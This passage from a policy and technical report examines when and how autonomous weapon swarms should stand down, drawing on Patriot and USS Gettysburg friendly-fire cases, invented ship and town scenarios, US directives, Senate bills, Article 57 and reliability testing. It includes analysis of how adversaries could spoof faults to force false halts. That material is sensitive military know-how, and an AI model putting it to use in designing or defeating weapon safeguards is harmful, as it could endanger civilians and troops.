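The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

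The sources disagree about what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post says the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, writing ten months earlier from unnamed Army sources, supports Hawley's account that the order was to bring the launchers up, which "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but that the official summary gave no details. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not discuss the order.

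Hawley's version is more likely. He studied the shootings for the Army, and Riggs had described much the same sequence long before. A short summary could also have turned an order that led directly to a launch into an "order to launch". But Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so nobody can check the exact sequence.

If Hawley is right, standby blocked only the last step before firing. It left the faulty classification, the interference and the automatic mode as they were, so the danger returned as soon as the launchers came off standby, when the crew had least time to check. Setting a launcher to "ready" prepared it and, in automatic mode, also authorized it to fire.

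Members of a swarm should return from a stand-down with their weapons still locked, and unlocking them should be a separate step. The operator's screen should also show what the next command will do. These precautions may add a few seconds, which is a reason to bring a defensive swarm back to readiness before the next attack instead of during it.

### Would more human control have helped?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot. Ding doubts that even more experienced crews could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to overrule the system. Hawley thinks training mattered more, but he also considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought that judgment was hindsight, and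 Central Command took no disciplinary action.

What happened to the second F/A-18 suggests that human control can work when operators have both time and other data to check the display against. According to Riggs, officers at another battery about 100 miles further back also saw a jet change to a missile on their screen. They had orders to launch, but they had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. Patriot crews could call up a target's speed, which helps to distinguish a jet from a ballistic missile.

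The shootings also led to too little trust in the system. The day after White's death, the crew of the battery that had shot him down saw 15 missiles on their screen at once and lost contact with their command centre. They had permission to fire but did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, so the crew were probably right, but they would have been defenceless if the missiles had been real.

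The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### A ship and a town

Two invented cases show which facts matter most. In the first, 12 interceptor drones protect a warship from four missiles flying at 250 metres per second. The ship detects the missiles 20 kilometres away, 80 seconds before they would hit. The swarm sends three interceptors against each missile, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping it.

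In the other case, ten munitions are circling a town of 5,000 people, looking for two rocket launchers that are not firing. An operator must approve each strike. Waiting an hour would do little harm, but a mistaken strike could kill a family in the street.

| One fact changes | Ship | Town |
|---|---|---|
| The operator loses contact | Carry on within the area and time set beforehand | Lock the weapons and leave the town |
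| One member is suspect | Exclude it and reassign its target | Lock it, and hold all fire until its reports are off the shared map |
| Target recognition is doubtful | Fire only at objects with a missile's speed and course | Hold all fire |

With 12 interceptors, each of the four missiles has a 12.5% chance of getting through, so an average of 0.5 missiles reach the ship. Excluding one suspect interceptor leaves one missile facing two interceptors instead of three, which raises the average only to 0.625. If the operator can't tell which interceptor is at fault and excludes six, the average rises to 1.5. If the whole swarm halts, all four missiles get through. Excluding a suspect interceptor is worthwhile if it may attack the wrong object or mislead the others. If it is only more likely to miss, the ship is better off using it.

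Doubtful recognition is less of a problem for the ship because speed and course give it another way to identify a missile. A jet on its final approach to a carrier is much slower than a missile, although a fast jet further out may not be. The check also fails if the speed comes from the same false track, so the swarm should measure speed with a separate sensor. Over the town, speed can't distinguish a parked launcher from a parked lorry.

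Over the town, the swarm also needs to be able to hold fire without landing. The Sydney light show could let most of its lost drones fall into a harbour, but munitions that came down in the town would leave live warheads in the streets, so they should fly to open ground while they still can.

### When the ship's case starts to look like the town's

The case for letting the ship's swarm carry on is strong partly because nobody else is nearby. Real ships often have friendly aircraft around them. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea, hours after the carrier's strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. Both crew members ejected safely. A missile fired at another F/A-18 passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

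TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. The ship's identification system was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know. Its data link had also been failing, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators blamed the commanding officer's decision as well as the equipment, because other information available to him should have prevented the shot.

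Allied Kuwaiti air defences made a similar mistake in 2026, when they shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six aircrew survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Civilians may also be nearby. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Ding notes that the ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

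None of these cases involved a swarm, but they show that carrying on can do a defender much more harm than wasting interceptors. If the presence of friendly jets raised the cost of letting an unfit swarm continue from 20 to 180 in the earlier cost formula, the threshold for stopping would fall from 75% to 25%. The ship could still fire at objects that were clearly missiles, but there would be much more reason to wait before firing at an uncertain one.

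The town's case also changes if the rocket launchers start firing at troops, because waiting then leads to deaths. That justifies checking faster or sending a different weapon whose target recognition is sound. It does little to justify a strike by munitions that may have misidentified a lorry as a launcher, because hitting the lorry would not protect the troops.

### Lockheed Martin's drone wall

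Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 9 September that it had tested a system called CARI (Coordinated Autonomous Remote Intercept) at a US Army event. After a radar detected an opposing swarm, a launcher released defensive drones that formed a three-dimensional wall in the swarm's path. The drones reshaped the wall as the attackers moved or split up. The company says the wall "remained effective" after two drones temporarily lost connectivity.

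This is encouraging but weak evidence that a damaged defence still works. The company does not say how many drones it used, how long the outage lasted or how it measured effectiveness. Losing two drones out of four would be a much harder test than losing two out of 40. The drones showed they could lock on to attackers, but the company reports no interceptions.

The demonstration illustrates a useful middle course, in which a drone carries on holding its place in a wall without attacking anything. In CARI, the operator must switch modes before the drones can lock on to individual attackers. If the operator's link failed before that switch, the wall might stay up without being able to intercept, which would be safe for friendly aircraft but not for anyone behind the wall.

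### An enemy who wants the swarm to stop

Any predictable stand-down rule gives an adversary a reason to fake degradation, because making a healthy swarm look faulty may be easier than destroying it. Without such a rule, an adversary gains more from causing a real malfunction, because the swarm will keep attacking with bad information and may hit its own side or civilians. The US directive's definition of failure covers both cases. It includes "actual or perceived degradation" and lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes.

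An adversary gains less by faking signs of compromise if the swarm excludes only the suspect members instead of halting entirely. In the ship example, a false alarm that halted the whole swarm would let 3.5 more missiles through on average, while one that removed a single interceptor would let through only an eighth of a missile more. But an adversary might try to trigger one exclusion after another. To limit this, designers could set a minimum number of defenders and allow only a person to reduce the swarm below it. The swarm would then take longer to remove compromised members if there really were many of them.

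Requiring independent evidence before halting also makes it harder for an adversary to force a false halt. If an adversary has a 30% chance of faking each of two warning signs, and the attempts are independent, a swarm that halts only when it sees both has a 9% chance of being fooled. If one kind of interference can produce both signs, that chance may remain as high as 30%. As the Patriot batteries show, two reports can easily look independent when they are not. Waiting for a second sign also lets some real faults continue for longer, so this approach suits the ship better than the town, where one credible warning should be enough to hold fire.

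A graded response limits what the adversary gains from each false alarm. Over the town, the swarm can stop attacking and keep searching, so a false alarm mostly gives the enemy time. The ship has fewer useful options, because a defence that withholds fire for 80 seconds has failed completely. It can do little more than require a speed check or confirmation from a second sensor before each shot.

Repeated false alarms could keep a swarm restricted for a whole mission, or lead its operators to ignore warnings, including real ones. Changing the alarm thresholds between missions may make them harder to exploit, but the operators still need to know what the swarm will do. A ship that a swarm defends should also have another defence, such as guns, that does not rely on the same sensors and links, so that its crew can stop a swarm they no longer trust without leaving the ship undefended.

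## What do military policy, law and treaty talks require?

A Pentagon directive requires an autonomous weapon to stop, or to ask its operator, if it can't keep an attack within set limits. Operators must also be able to switch it off. The Pentagon can rewrite this directive without Congress, and some senators want to put similar duties into law. A treaty also obliges most states to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is the wrong one. None of these rules sets a numerical threshold, and they were written for a single weapon or "system" rather than a swarm.

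### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of what the weapon is meant to do. The causes it lists include enemy interference, software errors, confusing controls and unforeseen situations. All four faults in the valley search would count as failures. The definition mainly guides designers, who have to make failures rarer and less harmful. Classing a fault as a failure doesn't oblige anyone to stop the weapon.

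Under the separate duty to stop, a weapon must complete each attack within a period, an area and any other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose Member 8 may attack only in the northern half of the valley, and its position estimate becomes too poor to show which half it is in. It must then end the attack or get operator input, and if its link is down, it has to end the attack.

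This works for limits that a weapon can measure, such as area and time. A munition that has misidentified a tractor as a truck is within both limits and, by its software's classification, attacking what the operator intended. The duty still applies, but nothing on board would cause the weapon to carry it out.

For that kind of fault, the directive relies on people. One of its ethical principles is that the Pentagon must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The controls must show the weapon's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the Pentagon classes a weapon as "operator-supervised", its designers must also let operators end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is much harder than providing a button. In the earlier reaction-time example, a working button would not have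 helped in the last 400 metres of the munition's flight.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for requiring that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without explaining what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticised the 2023 version for replacing "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was only a matter of house style.

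The directive also requires monitoring, but most of it is slower than what a swarm needs in flight. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must check that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. Such monitoring could reveal over several months that dusty roads confuse the recognition software, but it would not stop a strike.

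In practice, even slow monitoring may not happen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring, but the director of the review said that a memo is not an instruction. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it can't show how common the problem is.

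### Which swarms can skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against urgent or mass attacks, if they target objects and not people
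- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The interceptors that protect the warship would be exempt. The valley swarm would be too, because an operator approves every strike, but its exemption depends on what the operator approves. A particular column of trucks counts as a "specific target group", so a swarm that attacks only that column is semi-autonomous. A model of truck does not, so if the operator approved attacks on any truck of that model in the valley, the same aircraft would be an autonomous weapon and would need the review.

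An exempt weapon must still be able to end an attack that it can't keep within limits. The directive also lets the deputy defence secretary waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the weapon must still meet this requirement. Senior officials use the review to verify that the weapon can end an attack, so a waiver removes a check on that ability when the Pentagon is most rushed. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a measure that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

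The directive requires a new review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Connecting approved munitions with new coordination software might well count as a substantial change, since it changes how they choose and share targets, but the directive leaves that judgement to officials.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for revising the existing definitions rather than replacing them. By early December there was no public text and no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued an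 update. It may have issued one without releasing it, but the 2023 directive is the latest public version.

In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) lists two questions that bear directly on stand-downs: how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had studied adversaries who might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon to turn allies against hosting American forces.

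Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he also wants Congress to write human judgement into law. Armies' strong interest in weapons that work is not enough by itself, because the Patriot shootings show that an army can field a weapon with known faults.

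The Pentagon's directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and attack targets without further operator involvement, and it explains how to get them approved. The Pentagon told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. That may describe how the Pentagon uses its weapons, but it does not describe the directive. The military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, also anticipates that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

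### A supplier's off-switch and a commander's

NSPM-11 also addresses who may switch military AI off, and it requires AI in national security agencies to be controllable. The White House defines this as being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it when necessary. The definition covers both parts of a stand-down, detecting the fault and acting on it, but it doesn't specify who acts, how quickly, or whether they must stop the weapon.

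The memorandum also requires robustness, meaning that a system maintains a level of performance even outside its intended conditions. In a swarm, the two requirements can conflict. Under jamming, a robust swarm continues its attack, but its operator may no longer be able to monitor or correct it. The memorandum doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) specifies that this approval must come beforehand. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

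The order came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercive actions. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls the limit on suppliers the memorandum's most striking provision.

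The memorandum restricts only the supplier's off-switch, not the commander's. A supplier's off-switch lets a company stop its product from outside the chain of command, for instance by cancelling a licence or shutting down a server the swarm needs. A commander's off-switch is the abort command, the permission that lapses or the lock on weapon release.

The memorandum's policy has a good military reason. A company that could disable a ship's interceptors during an attack could endanger the crew, and so could anyone who broke into the company's computers. But the supplier may be the first to learn that its software is faulty. Suppose the developer of the valley swarm's recognition software discovers, from another customer's flights, that the software mistakes tractors for trucks. Under the policy, the developer should not be able to disable or correct the software until the government approves.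 A contract could limit the delay by requiring the developer to warn commanders immediately and by naming an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

The rule is less clear about safeguards inside the weapon. The most natural reading is that it allows a lock that disables the weapon when the position error gets too large, even if a company wrote the lock's software. The company can't operate the lock after delivery, and the government accepted the design.

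### Three Senate bills

In June 2026 several senators, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI. Three of them deal directly with degraded weapons.

| Bill and sponsor | Requirement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656, Kirsten Gillibrand, 2 June | Procedures for deactivating the system, and a fallback if it degrades | Applies "as appropriate to the application" |
| S. 4682, Mark Kelly, 4 June | Fail-safes that let people take manual control | Applies only where practicable and appropriate to the design |
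| S. 4697, Adam Schiff, 8 June | No attacks on targets that no operator has selected, if communications degrade or fail | This safeguard covers only communication faults |

Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, comes closest to describing the problem. It would require fail-safe mechanisms "to enable manual control" when a system is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack. But the whole list of design requirements applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the fail-safe clause applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that manual control is not appropriate for a munition designed without a radio link, and the weapon that is hardest to stop would then be exempt.

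The clause also relies on the wrong remedy. Manual control of a distant aircraft needs a link, and jamming may be what has cut it. An engineer would call a weapon fail-safe if it locked itself when the link failed, whether or not anyone could take over. The bill would be stronger if it required either manual control or an automatic lock. (It also states that it does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats, provided that human supervision is part of the design.)

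Under Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, an uncrewed weapon with degraded or lost communications could continue against a target that an operator had already selected but could not choose a new one. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, but the Pentagon dropped it in 2023.

This would suit the town, where ten munitions are searching near civilians, but it could be disastrous for the ship. If jamming cut the link before the operator had selected any targets, the interceptors would have to let all four missiles through. If the operator had already selected the four as a group, the swarm could keep engaging them but would have to ignore a fifth that appeared later. An exception for defence against incoming missiles, within a preset area and time, would solve most of this problem.

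Schiff's bill is also stricter than the directive about resuming an attack. If a weapon can't stay within its limits, it must end the attack until the operator and commander have evaluated the problem. They must also identify what was wrong and recommend changes before preparing to attack again. This would prevent a swarm from resuming just because an alarm had stopped, but a defensive swarm that had to stop would be useless for the rest of an 80-second missile attack.

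Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has the most useful wording for choosing a threshold. Before deployment, a senior official would have to ensure that operators have procedures for deactivating or overriding the system, including "the circumstances requiring such actions". The Pentagon would therefore have to decide in advance what should trigger a stand-down. It could still choose a poor trigger, but lawyers and commanders could challenge that choice before the mission.

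### A record of failures and near misses

Kelly's bill would also create a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and failures in how people and machines work together. It would model the system on aviation safety reporting as far as practicable, share the lessons within the department and brief Congress in secret twice a year. Operators could report concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal.

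The repository would cover near misses, because the bill includes wrong selections that did not lead to an attack. If the valley swarm selected a tractor and the operator rejected the strike, the incident would still count. An army that recorded only mistaken strikes might see none for a year and conclude that the software was reliable, even if good operators had been catching its mistakes.

Incident reports alone can't show how common a fault is, though. Ten mislabelled tractors would be much more alarming in 100 flights than in 100,000. The Pentagon would also have to record how many flights went normally to estimate the probability of a fault, which is an input to the cost rule for stand-downs.

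Schiff's bill has a shorter provision for a repository, which the Pentagon's director of operational testing would run.

### Where the defence bill stands

These bills matter mainly for what they add to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the House version for fiscal 2027 as H.R. 8800 and the Senate version as S. 4784.

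Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Its text on autonomous weapons largely follows a bill from two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. Weapons would need supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and fail-safes for manual control. The draft also provides for an incident repository and would turn the directive's review process into law. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, so it has more support than the separate bills.

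The House committee approved its version late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide more of the details. It also includes a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. Incident reporting looks more likely to survive than the fail-safe clause because both versions include some form of it.

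Congress was still negotiating the final bill in late November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about congressional support for a new autonomous warfare command, which was also part of the negotiations. By then, there was no sign that either the fail-safe clause or the repository had become law.

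### The duty to cancel an attack

The law of war already has a rule for stand-downs. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Most states, including Britain, have joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

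Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack must stop if the target turns out to be civilian, such as a farmer's tractor, however important the mission is. But this duty applies only once the mistake "becomes apparent", and in a swarm there may be nobody looking. A monitor or a live picture makes it more likely that someone will notice in time. A commander can't avoid the duty by choosing not to look, because the same article requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets beforehand.

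The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. This wording is flexible enough to allow a swarm to work without constant supervision, within limits set before launch. Like the American phrase about appropriate judgement, it does not specify when an operator should stop the swarm.

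### Treaty talks

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want lethal autonomous weapons regulated internationally or banned. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

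The governments did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed working more slowly, over five years, towards a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty.

A December 2025 draft from the talks included a clause on timely deactivation and self-destruction. Negotiators have not yet settled whether the new rules will contain such a duty or how strong it will be. For a swarm, the important word would be "timely", because a stop order must arrive before the strike to prevent it. Self-destruction is a weaker safeguard because the mechanism can fail, as the duds in Lebanon showed.

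The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed some of the most specific limits. In 2021, it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants these weapons kept away from civilians and supervised by people who can intervene and deactivate them in time.

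The ICRC's concern with unpredictable weapons is about their effects, so a distributed swarm might not fall under the ban merely because its operator can't always tell which member will do what. If any of ten munitions might make the strike, but they can hit only one chosen truck, the effect is fairly predictable. It becomes much less predictable if a split in the network could lead to two strikes.

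### One weapon or a group?

The American rules leave it unclear whether a swarm is one weapon system or many. The answer affects what has to stop.

If each munition counts as a separate system, checking them individually can miss faults in coordination. For example, if two munitions struck the same approved truck after a network split, each would appear to comply with the directive.

If the whole swarm counts as one system, a single munition with a bad position could mean that the system can't keep its attack within limits, and every member would then have to stop or get new instructions. That is the right result over the town, but it would be a serious mistake for the ship because one faulty interceptor would take the other 11 out of action.

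Schiff's communications safeguard covers any weapon that is, or is part of, an uncrewed platform, which suggests that it applies to each aircraft separately. Gillibrand's bill fits a swarm better because it covers AI "applications", which could include the swarm's coordination software. The ICRC's limit on scale could cap how many strikes a swarm makes before a person has to approve more. Article 57 can cover a single aircraft or a whole swarm because it applies to an attack, which may involve any number of weapons.

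A rule for swarms would have to specify which members stop when one fails. A position error might require stopping only the affected munition, but a network split might require stopping every munition cut off from the rest, and a recognition fault might require stopping every munition that runs the same software. The rule should also make someone responsible for counting the members that have confirmed they are locked, because an operator who has stopped nine out of ten may believe that the whole swarm is safe.

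## How can a stand-down mechanism be shown to work?

A stand-down works only if the monitor detects the problem, the decision to stop comes in time, and the weapon carries it out and ends up in a safe state. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and most tests cover only one or two. Intervening may be the hardest part with a weapon, but Oğuz and colleagues note that methods for handling permanent faults in robot swarms often focus on detection and assume that someone can then repair the robot or intervene.

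### A chain of four links

All four links failed at the Melbourne drone show, from the missing wind warning to the fail-safe landings in the harbour.

The table gives invented probabilities for one munition in the valley search. Each figure assumes that the links before it have worked.

| Link | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The monitor detects the fault | 90% |
| The decision comes in time | 95% |
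| The weapon obeys | 99% |
| The resulting state is safe | 98% |
| All four | 83% |

The last figure, about 83%, is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98. The stand-down fails about one time in six, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. Halving the number of missed detections would raise the overall success rate to 88%, while halving the number of disobeyed orders would add less than half a percentage point.

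The calculation is correct only if testers measure each link while the fault is present. A radio may normally deliver 99% of stop orders but only half under jamming. If jamming also caused the fault, the chance that the whole chain works falls from 83% to 42%. Testing the monitor and the radio separately would not reveal this drop.

The chance that every weapon stands down also falls as the number of weapons grows. If each of the ten munitions over the town independently has a 99% chance of standing down when ordered, the chance that all ten do is about 90%.

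### What a run of successes proves

If a stand-down fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, 2,995 trials would all succeed only about 5% of the time. An army that runs that many trials without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

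| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure raises the requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. Fixing the fault changes the system, so the count should then start again from zero.

A stand-down mechanism has to be tested in trials where something goes wrong. Three thousand flights without a fault would show how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not whether it would catch a fault. Success against one kind of fault is also weak evidence of success against another. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand separately for hardware, communication, coordination and target recognition faults would take about 12,000 trials, or more than three years of testing at ten trials a day.

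### Why 3,000 trials may count as 300

Ten munitions that each stand down once on 300 flights produce 3,000 results, but those results aren't independent. The munitions on one flight share the same weather, software and radio conditions. A standard correction for results that come in groups is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of results, m is the number of munitions per flight, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 545 independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 0.55% instead of 0.1%. If the munitions on a flight always succeed or fail together, the results are equivalent to only 300 trials. The correction is rough for rare failures, and it doesn't account for similarities between flights, such as all 300 taking place in summer.

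A software update weakens the old evidence further. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of introducing a defect that blocks one stand-down in ten. That adds an average failure risk of 0.2%, twice the limit that the 2,995 trials established.

Calculating reliability from trials assumes that future missions will resemble those trials, and a new adversary may make that assumption false. If a stand-down fails only under one rare set of conditions, random trials will seldom reveal the failure, but an adversary who discovers those conditions may recreate them on every mission. Testing therefore needs people who look for weaknesses as well as many routine trials.

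### Simulation, fault injection, hardware trials and proof

No single method can test the whole chain well. The table gives one example of each of the four main methods, all from research on unarmed robots or drones.

| Method | What the study tested | What failed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: Oğuz and colleagues | Formations of 20 robots with intermittent position errors | Detection missed about 78% of faults when they were rarest | The leader has no faults |
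| Fault injection: Borghoff and colleagues | A simulated safety board with a frozen clock | The board kept trusting old sensor readings | One computer can stand in for several separate ones |
| Hardware trial: Verdoucq and colleagues | Ten quadcopters outdoors, approached by an intruder | At one setting, the flock split into two layers | Tracks rebuilt from flight logs are accurate enough |
| Formal proof: Mehmood and colleagues | A braking rule that keeps neighbours apart | The guarantee breaks if one neighbour does not brake | Every member obeys the rule and senses accurately |

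Simulation can cover far more cases than real flights can. A swarm of ten members, each with four possible faults, has 40 single faults, 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three. But a simulation measures only the simulated swarm's failure rate, so if its designers left out dust on the road, a million successful runs would give no evidence about how the real swarm handles dust.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, in a simulation or on a real machine, and observing the response. Real faults may be too rare to provide thousands of trials, so fault injection is usually the most practical way to test detection and stopping together. However, testers inject only the faults they have thought of, so a monitor that catches all of these may still miss one that nobody expected.

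Hardware trials include the real radios, motors and weather, but they are slow and expensive. They are most useful for checking a simulation. Testers can run the same 50 cases in hardware and in simulation, and if a real munition takes eight seconds to lock where the simulated one took two, they should not trust the simulation's other timings. Even trials with real weapons can understate failure rates. M85 bomblets failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in tests.

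Formal proof can cover every possible sequence of events within a model, which trials can't do. The 15-second permission from the valley search is simple enough to prove. The rule is that an unlocked weapon always has time left on its timer:

- The weapon starts locked, so the rule holds at the start.
- A valid renewal sets the timer to 15 seconds, so an unlocked weapon has time left.
- Each tick of the clock removes one second and locks the weapon if the timer reaches zero, so a weapon that is still unlocked has time left.

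If nothing else can change the timer or open the lock, the weapon cannot stay unlocked for more than 15 seconds after its last valid renewal. But the proof assumes that the clock runs and the lock closes. A frozen clock like the one in Borghoff and colleagues' test would keep the weapon unlocked even if the proof were correct.

Proofs become harder when munitions depend on one another. The timer has 16 possible values (0 to 15) and the lock has two, so one munition has up to 32 states. Ten munitions have up to 32¹⁰ combinations, more than a million billion. If each lock works without the others, one proof covers every munition and engineers do not have to check all the combinations. This is a good reason to keep the lock separate from the coordination software.

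Mathematical proof helps least with target recognition. Nobody can write an exact definition of how a truck looks in every kind of light, so there is no complete rule to prove. Evidence that the monitor will notice when a tractor has been labelled as a truck has to come mainly from tests on difficult images and in real flights.

### When every member passes but the group fails

Suppose designers program each aircraft to forward a stop order to every other aircraft, so that the order can reach aircraft behind a ridge. Each aircraft passes its own test by forwarding the order promptly. The network can carry 100 messages a second.

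If each aircraft sends the stand-down order separately to every other aircraft, a trial with five aircraft produces 5 × 4 = 20 messages, which the network carries in 0.2 seconds. Fifty aircraft produce 50 × 49 = 2,450 messages, which take about 25 seconds. An aircraft waiting for one of the last messages flies about 490 metres before it receives the order. This delay occurs even though no aircraft is faulty, and the small trial would not have revealed it. If each aircraft instead broadcast the order once to everyone in range, the network would carry only 50 messages, which would take half a second.

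Testers can look for such effects by enlarging the group in steps and checking whether delays grow faster than expected. They don't always need a full fleet of real aircraft. DARPA's OFFSET trials mixed virtual members with physical ones, which is a sensible compromise if the virtual members also add traffic to the real network.

### What US policy requires of testing

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, even for weapons that are exempt from senior review. This testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises when parts interact in ways the designers did not plan. The directive does not mention swarms, but the flood of forwarded stop orders would fit this description. However, analysis is a weaker requirement than a trial, and the directive does not specify how large a group to test.

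After initial operational tests, changes to a weapon must be suitably tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states", which for a munition might include locked, searching, cleared to attack and attacking. Each new or revised state must be tested separately if the Pentagon's test director orders it.

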